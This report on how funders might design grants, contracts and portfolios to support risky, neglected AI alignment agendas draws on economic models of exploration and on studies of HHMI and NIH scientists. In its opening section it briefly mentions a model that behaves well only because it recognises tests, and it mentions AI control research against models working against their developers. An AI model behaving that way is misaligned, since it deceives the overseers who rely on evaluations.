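# Designing alignment research funding that rewards risky and unconventional agendas

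## What a funder can change, and why it matters for alignment research

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent bad outcomes from AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide for people seeking grants, acknowledges that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and researchers disagree about which approaches could solve it. The systems that worry them most will be more capable than any they can experiment on now, and they disagree about whether techniques that work today will still work then. They also disagree because it is hard to tell success from failure. A model that behaves well in a test may have the goals its developers wanted, or it may have learned to recognize tests.

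Alignment researchers pursue many agendas. An agenda is a line of research that spans several projects and is based on its own idea of how to solve alignment. Some researchers try to infer a model's goals from its internal workings. Others work on AI control, looking for safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its developers. Others aim for mathematical guarantees. No one can say which agenda is right, so a funder can try to ensure that able people work on several, including some that will probably fail and that hardly anyone else is trying.

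Philanthropy is the largest visible source of money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. The 2026 forecasts for the main philanthropic funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $1.8 billion, but this includes some double counting and covers all of AI safety, not just alignment. Government grants are smaller. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs an Alignment Project with £27 million from governments, companies and foundations, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AI companies also pay their own alignment staff but rarely publish the sums, and the *Overview*'s old guess of $32 million a year for four companies is surely far too low now.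 A rough estimate is one to two billion dollars a year in AI safety grants, plus whatever the companies spend in-house. Much more may follow. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, spoke of some $40 billion a year for all causes if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public as planned.

### Risk, variance, novelty and neglect

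Most of the evidence on funding comes from economists who study science, and they use "risk" to mean the chance that a project fails to produce a usable result. In AI safety, the word usually means the chance that AI does harm. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that most failed research hurts nobody; it just doesn't advance the subject. They compare the time and money it used up to the price of a lottery ticket. A Cochrane review, which pools the existing studies of a medical treatment, has almost no scientific risk because a researcher who starts one can count on finishing and publishing it.

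Variance measures how widely a project's possible results differ in value. Archaeologists who dig at a site they have already surveyed will find something, so their scientific risk is low, but the find could be a few potsherds or a royal tomb. A high-variance project will probably yield little but has a small chance of a very large result. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 100 and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected value is 10, the same as that of a project certain to yield 10, but its standard deviation is 30 and the other's is zero. A funder that cares only about the average should be indifferent between them, but a researcher who needs something to show by next spring will prefer the certain one.

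Novelty is distance from what people have done before, and people often confuse it with risk. The Human Genome Project was new, but the techniques available when it began in 1990 were enough to guarantee that it would succeed eventually. Work can also be risky without being new. James Allison spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system's attack on cancer. By the mid-2000s, cancer vaccines had done badly, several antibodies of another type had caused dangerous side effects in healthy people, and drug companies had lost interest in the whole area. Allison took a large risk by continuing the same work with a small biotech firm. The resulting drug won approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023) makes the general point that many risky lines of work are old, and are risky because they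 have failed so often.

This is a problem for the evidence, because researchers mostly measure risk by novelty, for instance by checking whether a paper cites a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Allison's work could look safe by that measure. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) acknowledges that novelty is only one dimension of risk. Economists also distinguish exploration, or trying untested approaches, from exploitation, or continuing with approaches known to give results. Allison was exploring, since nobody had yet shown that his approach worked in patients.

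A research agenda is neglected when it has few people and little money relative to what it might contribute. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, give the example of Alzheimer's disease. For many years, American public money went mainly to the hypothesis that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the illness. Work on inflammation and on another protein, tau, got less, and then the amyloid drugs kept failing. But a field may also be empty because it has little to offer. Azoulay and Li note that outsiders find it hard to tell a lack of opportunity from a lack of resources, and that the two feed each other, because a field that makes no progress for lack of money then struggles to attract any.

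### Where the uncertainty in a project lies

Franzoni and Stephan break scientific risk down by asking what a project could find, how likely it is to find it, and what the finding would be worth. Their example is IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole that uses light sensors sunk in a cubic kilometre of ice to detect neutrinos, nearly massless particles from space. The method might have failed, since the team expected to find clear ice at around 500 metres and was wrong by about 1,000 metres. Events in space violent enough to send neutrinos through the detector might also have been too rare. Some of the project's value was unplanned, as the instrument placed in ice too shallow for its original purpose proved to be a very sensitive detector of supernovae.

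In alignment research too, a failure can come from the method or from the nature of the thing studied. An attempt to read a model's goals from its internals may fail because the tools are too crude, or because the internals contain nothing that qualifies as a goal, a problem better tools would not solve.

Sometimes nobody can sensibly estimate a proposal's chance of success, which Franzoni and Stephan call ambiguity. They imagine a reviewer who gives each of two proposals a 20 percent chance. The first uses a method that has worked in about a fifth of past attempts, while the reviewer's figure for the second is a guess. Most people prefer the known 20 percent, so the second proposal is at a disadvantage even if it is just as good. Much alignment research is probably in the second proposal's position, because there are no completed agendas from which to count successes.

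Their remedy depends on what is unknown. If a result would clearly be valuable but the chance of getting it is unclear, they suggest paying in stages, with an early milestone that tests feasibility. If the value is unclear, they suggest seed money for a preliminary look. If both are unclear, they suggest giving universities and institutes block grants and letting researchers explore. They describe these proposals as untested.

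### The three things a funder sets

A funder can set how long its support lasts, how it judges proposals and renewals, and how secure researchers' livelihoods are while they work. An AI company that employs alignment researchers sets the same three things through its contracts and performance reviews, so it counts as a funder too.

Katalin Karikó ran into all three. At the University of Pennsylvania she worked on turning synthetic messenger RNA into medicine. According to Franzoni and colleagues, she submitted more than 20 grant applications for this work and was repeatedly turned down. The university removed her from her faculty position, and in 1995 she accepted a lower post with no prospect of promotion. She kept going partly because a colleague, Drew Weissman, could support the early work from a grant he held for something else. Their key paper came out in 2005 and took ten years to reach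 500 citations. The technology was later used in the first Covid-19 vaccines to win approval. Franzoni and colleagues note that reviewers may have been timid, or may have seen a real obstacle in the body's immune reaction, which Karikó had not yet overcome. Her story is also told because she succeeded, and people who persisted as long without success don't have their careers written up.

How long a funder waits before judging work matters because unusual work tends to gain recognition late. Franzoni and colleagues report that highly novel papers are less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 percent for the first three years after publication, but nearly twice as likely after fifteen years. A funder that judges researchers by their citations after three years will therefore tend to back the wrong people. In alignment, however, there is pressure to judge work sooner, since Coefficient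 Giving thinks that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years.

*Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes the usual way of judging proposals, as practised at the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Reviewers score each proposal, and the agency ranks proposals by their average score, called the panel mean. It funds them in rank order until the money runs out, and normally refuses those below this cutoff, called the funding line. If one reviewer loves a proposal and another hates it, its average score is mediocre. Two alternatives are meant to avoid this problem. A partial lottery draws at random among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough, and a golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would refuse.

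Franzoni and Stephan would rather have reviewers estimate the value *u*₁ and probability *P*₁ of the main result, and do the same for any likely side result. A formula would then compute the overall score, so a proposal could no longer be rejected for its low chance of success without anyone considering the value of succeeding. The expected value is *u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂. Their published formula adds a further term, (*u*₁ + *u*₂)*P*₁*P*₂, for the case where both results occur, but the simple sum already includes that case, so the extra term counts it twice and inflates the scores of projects with side results. *Against misleading technocratic precision in research evaluation and wider policy* (Stirling, 2023) criticizes the idea on the broader grounds that such precision is misleading.

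When the first term of a grant or post ends, the funder judges the work again and decides whether to renew support. Failure tolerance means not treating poor early results as a reason to withdraw that support. Azoulay and Li warn that basing renewal on publication counts can push scientists to squeeze papers out of weak projects they ought to drop.

A long grant does not by itself give a researcher a secure livelihood. Relying on five years of funding is less risky for a professor with a permanent salary than for someone who will be unemployed in year six. Many American medical researchers hold "soft money" posts, in which they must raise most of their own pay from grants. Franzoni and colleagues argue that such posts move the risk from the university to the researcher, who then avoids it. CVs make this worse. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) observe in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*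 that a CV lists what a scientist produced but omits bold attempts that came to nothing, so a brave failure looks much like idleness. They include this problem in a formal model.

### Why a funder can afford failures that a researcher cannot

Suppose an alignment agenda takes five years to try and has a 5 percent chance of working. These numbers are invented, but the comparison that follows doesn't depend much on their exact values. A researcher who tries two such agendas in a decade has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. A funder that backs forty has an 87 percent chance, provided the agendas succeed or fail independently. The funder should expect about 38 failures, which is normal for a funder, but each one may end a researcher's career.

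Azoulay and Li make the same argument on a grander scale, with 200,000 projects at $1 million each, every one a very long shot at curing cancer. Few organisations would buy a single one, yet the whole set would have an 87 percent chance of producing a cure. (They print the odds for each project as 0.00001 percent, which would give the set a chance of only 2 percent. Their total needs odds of about one in 100,000.)

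A funder needs agendas that differ in what they assume. If all forty agendas rest on one assumption about how future AI systems will work, and it is false, they fail together. The funder can't check for this by scoring each proposal alone, yet Franzoni and colleagues note that most agencies take proposals one by one in order of score. Coefficient Giving at least spreads its money. It recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, and $10 million to start an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

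### A question that evidence can answer

These arguments make a case in principle for longer support, more forgiving judgement and safer livelihoods. Whether these changes work in practice depends on whether any of them leads researchers to try different things, and whether that produces better results. Researchers could try different things without getting better results, since they can use their freedom to pursue bad ideas.

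It is hard to tell what a funder can change. If scientists on generous grants do bolder work, the grant may have changed what they do (a treatment effect), or the scheme may have attracted and chosen people who were already bold (a selection effect). Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, stress that the rule for choosing winners also changes who applies. If selection explains the whole pattern, a funder that gives the same terms to all the researchers it already funds will not make their work bolder.

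The cleanest way to separate the two is to assign the terms of support at random. Azoulay and Li suggest that funders unwilling to run a full lottery could screen out weak applications and randomise among the rest, or compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. Some governments have begun to run such tests on their own funding. According to the Institute for Progress, a unit that Britain set up in 2024 has produced evidence on partly random awards and on how consistent reviewers are.

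Azoulay and Li say that counting papers would be the wrong way to measure "better results" from a grant meant to let people fail. They add that a grant may help its holder publish first without helping the field, if a rival was about to publish the same idea. This is less of a worry with a neglected agenda, which may have no rival researchers, but few people may be able to judge whether the work was good.

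## Economic models of why researchers avoid risk

Economists usually study why researchers avoid risk with principal-agent models, in which a funder (the principal) pays a researcher (the agent) for work the funder cannot fully observe. They then work out which terms would lead a self-interested researcher to do what the funder wants. These models show how someone could be hard-working and keen on discovery and still be right to avoid risk, though they can't establish how real scientists behave.

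### Why a new method needs time

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) begins with a researcher who works alone for two periods and wants as many successes as possible. In each period, the researcher can exploit a known method or explore a new one whose chance of success is uncertain. The new method is less likely to succeed on the first try, but a success raises the researcher's estimate of its chances above those of the known method. A researcher who explores therefore tries the new method once, keeps it after a success, and returns to the known method after a failure.

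Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 30 percent chance of being good, and it succeeds 90 percent of the time if it is good and 10 percent if it isn't. Its chance of success on the first try is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If that try succeeds, the probability that the method is good rises from 30 to 79 percent, and the chance of success on the next try is about 0.735. If it fails, the researcher returns to the known method. A researcher who tries the new method first can therefore expect 0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58 successes in each later period, compared with 0.5 for one who never tries it.

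| Periods of support | Expected successes, known method throughout | Expected successes, new method tried first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

Exploring yields 0.16 fewer expected successes than the known method in the first period and 0.08 more in every later period, so it takes three periods to break even. (A researcher who also dropped the new method after a success followed by a failure would do slightly better, because the two results cancel out and the method looks as doubtful as it did at the start.) Someone with a grant for one or two periods should therefore stick to the known method, however bold they are. The same applies to a whole field with only two periods left, which is a problem for alignment if powerful AI is close.

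Now suppose the funder offers four periods but stops paying after a failure in the first. The known method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 expected successes, and the new one yields 0.34 + 0.34 × 3 × 0.735 = 1.09. Exploring had the higher expected total when all four periods were guaranteed, but now it has the lower one. About two-thirds of explorers fail in the first period, and this rule prevents them from returning to the known method. So a funder can advertise a four-year grant and still push applicants toward the choice they would make on a one-year grant.

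Manso adds that a team should explore more than a lone researcher would, because everyone can adopt a method that works. A research field is a team in this sense. Even with only two periods, the new method in the example would be worth trying if several other people could use it in the second. But the person who tries it still bears the whole loss in the first period, so the researcher's interests begin to diverge from the funder's.

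### What the funder should pay for

In the full model the researcher can also shirk. Both methods take effort, the funder sees only successes and failures, and pay can't go below zero. Manso looks for the cheapest set of payments that gets the researcher to explore.

Unlike in ordinary performance pay, the funder should pay nothing extra for a success in the first period, because the known method is the easier way to get one. The funder should pay for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each has one success.

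Sometimes the funder should pay for an early failure, depending on which results are the best evidence that the researcher explored. With the numbers above, two successes in a row have a probability of 0.25 under either method, so the funder can't use them to infer which one the researcher used. A failure in the first period has a probability of 0.66 under the new method and 0.5 under the known one, so it is weak evidence of exploring. If the new method also takes enough extra effort, Manso's cheapest contract includes a payment for that failure. A researcher might be tempted to do nothing and collect it, so the contract must also pay enough for two successes to make working more attractive than doing nothing.

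If a new method takes much more work than the known one, the funder has to commit for long enough to see later results. No series of one-period contracts will get researchers to try the new method, because a bonus for success this year encourages them to use the known one, and a bonus for failure encourages them to do nothing. For work with a known method, Manso finds that short contracts do just as well as long ones.

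Manso's model supports job security only in some cases, although people often cite this kind of result in its favour. The threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and exploration, so it can help or hurt, depending on whether researchers are more tempted to be idle or to stick to safe work. In alignment, people who have chosen an unpopular agenda over a better-paid job are probably not inclined to be idle, which favours security. The model also requires prompt feedback, because researchers who don't know that their first attempt failed can't switch to another. A funder that provides five years of money and no further contact tolerates failure but doesn't give researchers the feedback they need.

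Promising to tolerate failure may not be enough either. Manso describes how Bank of America set up a central fund for experiments and used 25 branches to test new services. The bank gave the team a target failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to sell themselves to the bank and feared that too many failures would count against them. Executives considered raising the target to 40 percent, though that might not have addressed this fear.

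Grants rarely come with bonuses for results. Carnehl and colleagues translate Manso's scheme into a longer grant, tolerance of early failure and a reward for long-term success. They suggest that access to later grants could serve the same purpose as performance pay. Manso and two colleagues later studied the idea in the life sciences by comparing Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with scientists on NIH grants.

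### Models that favour early success

Carnehl and colleagues review several models in which the researcher has a single project and decides only whether to work on it. In these models, the reward for finishing should stay level or fall over time, because a researcher who expects a bigger reward next year has a reason to wait. This is compatible with Manso's advice, which addresses a different problem. The funder should pay for speed if researchers are likely to put work off, and for later success if they are likely to choose something safe.

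*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can keep thinking up new approaches, each of which may be sound or flawed, to a problem that may be easy or hard. When an approach yields nothing, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. A solver who knew how hard the problem was would never have reason to return to an abandoned approach. When the difficulty is unknown, the best plan alternates between trying new approaches and revisiting old ones. After several approaches have failed, the solver suspects that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem a short unsuccessful attempt is only weak evidence against an approach. This is a reason to reopen some alignment agendas that people dropped early, especially those dropped after a year or two.

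Wu then adds an investor who pays an entrepreneur with a share of any success. The entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few. If the two learned nothing about the problem along the way, the investor should offer the largest share for early success, because approaches tried early keep improving the odds later. But as both become more pessimistic about the problem, the investor has a reason to raise the share again to keep the search going. Whether the best contract tolerates early failure depends on which effect is stronger, so Manso's advice looks less general than people sometimes assume.

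Funders also have to decide how to use progress reports. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, considers findings that only the researcher sees, such as a promising microscope reading. Once a project looks good, a smaller bonus is enough to keep the researcher working, so the funder would like to reduce the bonus when the researcher reports good news, but then the researcher would hide it. Li shows that the funder can do no better than announce a schedule of bonuses in advance and ignore the reports when paying them. The bonuses rise during a research stage, then drop to a level at which only researchers who have privately seen good signs will continue. Li compares this with NIH, which reads annual reports to decide whether a grant should continue but generally fixes the yearly amounts at the start.

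Manso, Wu and Li all assume that everyone can recognize a success. A drug company can use a clinical trial to tell whether a drug works. Alignment researchers often lack a test that clear, so a funder that promised a large reward for solving alignment would have trouble deciding when to pay. The parts of these models about time and commitment therefore apply to alignment more easily than the parts about bonuses.

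### Why failure looks like idleness

Gross and Bergstrom ask why scientists, who largely run their own profession, don't set it up to reward risk. In their 2024 model, the principal is the scientific community, which distributes jobs, money and prestige but can judge its members only by what they publish.

Each scientist chooses a level of scientific risk, *r*, and a level of effort, *e*, both between 0 and 1. The number *r* is the chance that a study yields nothing publishable even at full effort. The result has a scientific value *v*, which is zero if the scientist can't publish it. Riskier studies produce publishable results less often, but those results are more valuable. More effort improves the odds of success at any level of risk. The scientist dislikes effort but is indifferent to risk itself.

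In the simplest version, the chance of publishing is *e*(1 − *r*), where *e* is the scientist's effort and *r* is the study's risk. A scientist who works at full effort on a study with *r* = 0.5 will fail half the time, as will one who works at 62.5 percent effort on a study with *r* = 0.2. Colleagues who see a gap on the CV can't tell these two scientists apart, so they treat it as evidence of both risk-taking and low effort.

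If scientists earned as much for failures as for publications, they would have no reason to work hard, so the community has to pay more for publications. But this penalizes scientists who choose risky studies, because they fail more often. The community could make up for it by paying far more for major discoveries than for minor ones. That would make scientists' incomes very uneven, and Gross and Bergstrom assume, as economists usually do, that people dislike risking their income. The community therefore compromises by paying enough for publications to make people work while keeping income gaps fairly small. As a result, scientists take less risk than would be best for science.

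In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the average value of a publication equals *r*, so expected output per scientist is *e* × (1 − *r*) × *r*. Output peaks at 0.25, with full effort and *r* = 0.5. If each scientist's pay equalled the value of their result, one who cared only about average income would choose *r* = 0.5. But Gross and Bergstrom assume that well-being rises with the square root of pay, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. A scientist with those preferences would choose *r* = 1/3. Paying in proportion to scientific value therefore leads these scientists to take less risk than would maximize output.

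Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, output is about 0.203, and solving the example's equations gives risk of about 0.37 and effort of about 0.87. A planner who cared about output above all could get the full 0.25, almost a quarter more, by cutting the pay for a failed study from about 0.07 to 0.03 and making pay rise more steeply with the value of a discovery. These changes would make scientists' pay less secure and reduce their well-being, after subtracting the burden of their effort, from about 0.34 to 0.26.

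If scientists' actions were visible, the community could ask for *r* = 0.5 and full effort and pay every scientist 0.25 regardless of results. Output would match the planner's, and well-being would be 0.40. The problem therefore arises because effort is hidden and scientists fear an uncertain income.

Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects just the chance of publishing. For the case where effort also improves the quality of what scientists publish, they offer a second numerical example and a plausible argument, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out exceptions.

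### What the model leaves out

Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike, but ability varies. Curry points out in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* that failure can be a sign of incompetence as well as laziness, which makes a scientist who worked hard and failed look even worse. Willingness to take risks also varies, which Gross and Bergstrom's model leaves out. A funder that wants twenty people on long-shot agendas may only need to select twenty who mind risk less, rather than change the preferences of the whole profession.

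Gross and Bergstrom's model also gives each scientist a single study. Over a career, a scientist can mix safe and risky studies, and doing several risky ones makes it unlikely that all of them fail. Five studies that each fail half the time will all fail only about 3 percent of the time. This helps a biologist whose experiments take six months much more than someone pursuing agendas that each have a 5 percent chance of success, since five of those would all fail 77 percent of the time and each could take years. The model probably understates the problem for this kind of work, unless researchers can salvage something useful from a failed agenda, a skill that Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge but leave out of the model.

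Curry also objects to giving every unpublishable result a value of zero, because a record of what didn't work can save others from repeating it. Journals discard such results anyway, and *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), a model of how researchers choose their questions, offers a reason: nobody can tell a proper search that found nothing from a search that wasn't done properly. A funder could respond by treating a careful account of a failed agenda as a product of the grant, if it contained enough detail, such as code and abandoned proofs, to show that somebody had done the work.

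Incentives may not be the only cause of caution. O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* simulates 100 labs whose members never respond to incentives. Cautious labs succeed 80 percent of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Bold labs succeed less often but earn 2 to 20 units per success, depending on the simulation. In every round an old lab closes, and a former student of a successful lab opens a new one.

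Bold labs can spread even when they earn less credit on average, because the few that do very well collect most of the credit and train many of the next generation. They lose this advantage if their success is hard to pass on. A student from a cautious lab can continue the supervisor's line of work, whereas a student from a bold one may need a brilliant new idea. O'Connor offers this as a possible mechanism and doesn't claim to have shown that it operates in real science. If it does, a funder might get more from supporting the students of bold researchers through their first independent years than from giving the supervisor another prize.

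### When someone can watch the work

Of Gross and Bergstrom's assumptions, hidden effort matters most to a funder, because a funder may be able to make effort visible. They find that if the community can observe effort, scientists take the right amount of risk even when the risk stays hidden. This is because the community can pay a fixed wage to anyone who puts in the work, and a scientist on that wage loses nothing by failing and has no reason to avoid risk.

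Gross and Bergstrom argue that what a university supervisor sees of a researcher's work makes little difference, because supervisors mostly reward people according to how the rest of the field regards them. Curry is more hopeful and suggests that better line managers could track and reward effort if institutions had their own money for it. An AI company is better placed than a university to do this, because its managers can see the code and the failed training runs and can promote someone without asking journal referees. Its researchers may still worry about their CVs if their next job is likely to be somewhere else.

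Monitoring researchers' effort helps less if risky work is also harder. Gross and Bergstrom assume it isn't, though they admit it may be. In Manso's model, the new method can take more effort than the known one, so a researcher on a flat salary might work full days but stick with the known method. Manso's remedy is to pay partly for what the researcher seems to be doing and partly for results, relying less on results the better the funder can observe the work. Payment for results would be unnecessary only if the funder could observe the work perfectly. A manager may also see that someone works sixty hours a week without knowing whether their agenda makes sense.

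An outside foundation sees less of a researcher's work than an employer does, but it can inspect it. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which inspections are costly and reveal whether the researcher has been working, and the funder does best to inspect at fixed intervals. In another model, by Maurer and Scotchmer, the funder gives everyone a first grant and renews it only for those who did the work. The threat of losing renewal motivates only researchers who expect to have more ideas worth funding, and the others take the first grant without doing the work. Both models make continued support depend on the researcher's work rather than on luck. For a foundation, that suggests asking at renewal what a grantee tried, how well they tried it and what they would do next, before asking whether it succeeded.

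### Why the projects should differ

Better terms may persuade more people to take long shots, but the funder still has to choose which ones to back. Suppose it backs thirty projects, each with a 3 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent.

Now suppose all thirty projects rely on the same assumption, for instance that future AI systems will reason in language people can read. The assumption has a 50 percent chance of being false, in which case every project fails. If it is true, each project has a 6 percent chance of succeeding. Each project still has a 3 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.94³⁰), or about 42 percent.

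The funder can raise the chance of at least one success back to about 60 percent without finding better projects. This happens if fifteen of the thirty rely on the assumption and the other fifteen work only if it is false, because fifteen projects, each with a 6 percent chance, can then succeed whether or not the assumption holds. If the second fifteen instead rely on an unrelated assumption that also has a 50 percent chance of being false, the chance of at least one success is about 51 percent. This is the argument for funding an agenda that contradicts what most of the field believes, even if it is no more likely to succeed than any other.

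The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, on the grounds that it combined assumptions no other group was exploring. The difficulty in diversifying this way is noticing what projects have in common. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail to see how far the failures overlap. One possible failure is that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. This could undermine both training a model on people's ratings of its answers and having two models debate in front of a judge, since both depend on somebody recognizing the better answer, even though a funder might classify them as different approaches.

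Investors in start-ups have the same problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) looks at 40 companies, each with a 4 percent chance of becoming a huge success. Spreading the money across industries helps, but the companies may still share locations or types of founder, which makes them more likely to fail together. Alignment projects could be linked in a similar hidden way if the researchers all came through one training programme or ran their experiments on the same family of models. Wu's unknown difficulty also links them, and a funder can't diversify away from it because every approach will struggle if the problem is very hard.

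Researchers left to themselves may not pursue a varied mix of strategies. *The simple economics of research portfolios* observes that many strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge. People who read the same papers may well pick the same promising strategy, so the field can become too narrow even when each person's choice is reasonable.

Variety also costs money. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied when the US Air Force should develop several designs at once. The case for doing so was clearest when it wanted a large advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. Early theoretical work in alignment fits these conditions well because its main cost is salaries. Agendas that need their own large training runs fit less well, and a funder may be able to afford only one or two.

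The calculations above also assume that one success is enough. The thirty projects produce 0.9 successes on average whether or not they share an assumption, but sharing one makes the successes more likely to occur together. This is bad if any one success would solve the problem, but it can be good if a solution needs several working parts. The chance of at least three successes is about 6 percent when the projects are independent and 13 percent when they all rely on the one assumption. So a funder who thinks that a single agenda might solve alignment should spread its money across projects with different assumptions. A funder who expects a solution to need several results that fit together has a reason to concentrate some of its money on clusters of projects that share an assumption, and to vary the assumption between clusters.

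## Scientists compared under different grants and job contracts

Manso's model predicts that researchers will try more new methods if their funder commits for several years and doesn't drop them after an early failure. Real careers offer a way to check this, because equally good scientists often work on very different terms. Some have to describe a project before they get any money, while others can spend it as they like, and only some will lose their jobs if the next few years go badly. But funders and employers don't assign these terms at random, so it's easy to mistake a difference between the scientists for an effect of the terms.

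### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. One group worked for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a medical charity that employs scientists but leaves them in their university labs. The other relied mainly on NIH grants.

An HHMI appointment ran for five years, and HHMI usually renewed it at least once because the first review was lenient. The reviewers were eminent scientists who focused on a few of the investigator's best papers and gave detailed comments. An investigator who lost the appointment received some money for two more years while winding down. HHMI funded the person rather than a project, so investigators could drop a line of work without asking anyone.

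A standard NIH grant ran for three to five years and paid for a project with stated aims. NIH judged a renewal much as it judged a new application, and a scientist who failed to win one soon ran out of money. HHMI's terms are close to the terms that best encourage exploration in Manso's model, while NIH's are better suited to exploitation.

The HHMI group had 73 investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues drew their control group of about 400 scientists from past winners of competitive prizes for promising young life scientists. HHMI picks exceptional scientists, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would have been pointless.

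Even these prizewinners differed from the HHMI group, so Azoulay and colleagues used propensity-score weighting. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, then gave more weight to control scientists with a higher chance. They also used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels and so removes any advantage the HHMI investigators had all along. For example, if HHMI investigators went from two highly cited papers before the appointment to five afterwards, while similar control scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers (a gain of three minus a gain of one).

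After these adjustments, HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the control group and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers that get fewer citations, allowing for their age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues take the increase in flops as a sign of riskier bets, because flops should have become rarer if HHMI had merely chosen people who were about to get better at everything. But output grew by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, so the chance that any one paper would flop hardly changed. A larger lab doing the same kind of work would also have produced about a third more flops, which makes the increase weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks. Lab size is a worse explanation for the highly cited papers,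 which grew by 96 percent. Their share of all papers rose by about two-fifths (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41).

The investigators also changed what they worked on. Their papers had newer subject keywords than the control group's papers, and the keywords changed more after the appointment. Their papers were also cited in a wider range of journals. The keywords are useful evidence because fame can't change a paper's subject, though it can bring extra citations.

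### What the HHMI result leaves open

Weighting can correct only for differences that appear in a scientist's record, but HHMI's selectors could also consider reputation and what they knew of unpublished work. Suppose a quarter of the 73 investigators were already working on a discovery that would multiply their highly cited papers by five, even without HHMI's terms. If the others' output had stayed the same, the group's total would still have doubled (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). This is an extreme case, but the selectors' job was to find such people. Nintil, a blog that covers research on science funding, calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true".

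Even if HHMI did cause the whole improvement, nobody can tell from this comparison which of its terms mattered. Investigators got a longer commitment, more money, freedom to change projects, better feedback and a famous name all at once. Each could produce more highly cited papers. Money pays for equipment and staff. A famous name attracts the best postdocs and may also make other scientists more likely to read and cite the work.

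The difference matters to a funder because some of these terms are much harder to provide than others. Letting grantees change projects takes almost no effort. Detailed comments from eminent scientists take up their time, which is scarce in a small field. An award would carry no prestige if every researcher held it. A funder that copied only HHMI's five-year term might get most of the benefit or none of it.

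The terms may also work only in combination, as in Manso's model, where a long grant encourages exploration only if an early failure doesn't end it. A funder that tested long grants with strict reviews, and then short grants with lenient reviews, could find no effect either time and wrongly conclude that neither length nor leniency matters. Azoulay told MIT News that scientists need a long horizon and the belief that their funder won't punish short-term failure. A funder can promise five years in a contract, but whether scientists believe it will tolerate failure probably depends on how it has treated earlier grantees.

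It is also unclear how far HHMI's approach would work for other scientists. Nintil notes that the institute concentrates on a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself is unsure how well the model can scale. Scientists will gain a lot from freedom if they have more good ideas than a project grant allows, but less if they have only one or none. The 73 investigators had all done outstanding work before HHMI hired them, so their results are weak evidence of how the same terms would affect someone two years out of a doctorate.

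### Money without a proposal

Universities in some countries give researchers block funding, which they can use without saying in advance what they will do with it. Unlike an HHMI appointment, it doesn't require an outstanding record. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, studied block funding in Japan. In the early 2000s, a professor's group at a national university got a standard research allowance of roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year, regardless of its past results. For more expensive work, the group needed other funding, usually a competitive government grant awarded through peer review.

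Wang and colleagues sampled papers from 2001 to 2006 with at least one author in Japan and asked an author of each where the project's funding had come from. About 27 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,399 professors. Asking directly avoids a problem with using the papers' acknowledgements, in which authors often thank every grant they hold and forget to mention block funding. Wang and colleagues called a project competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and three-quarters of the projects met that test.

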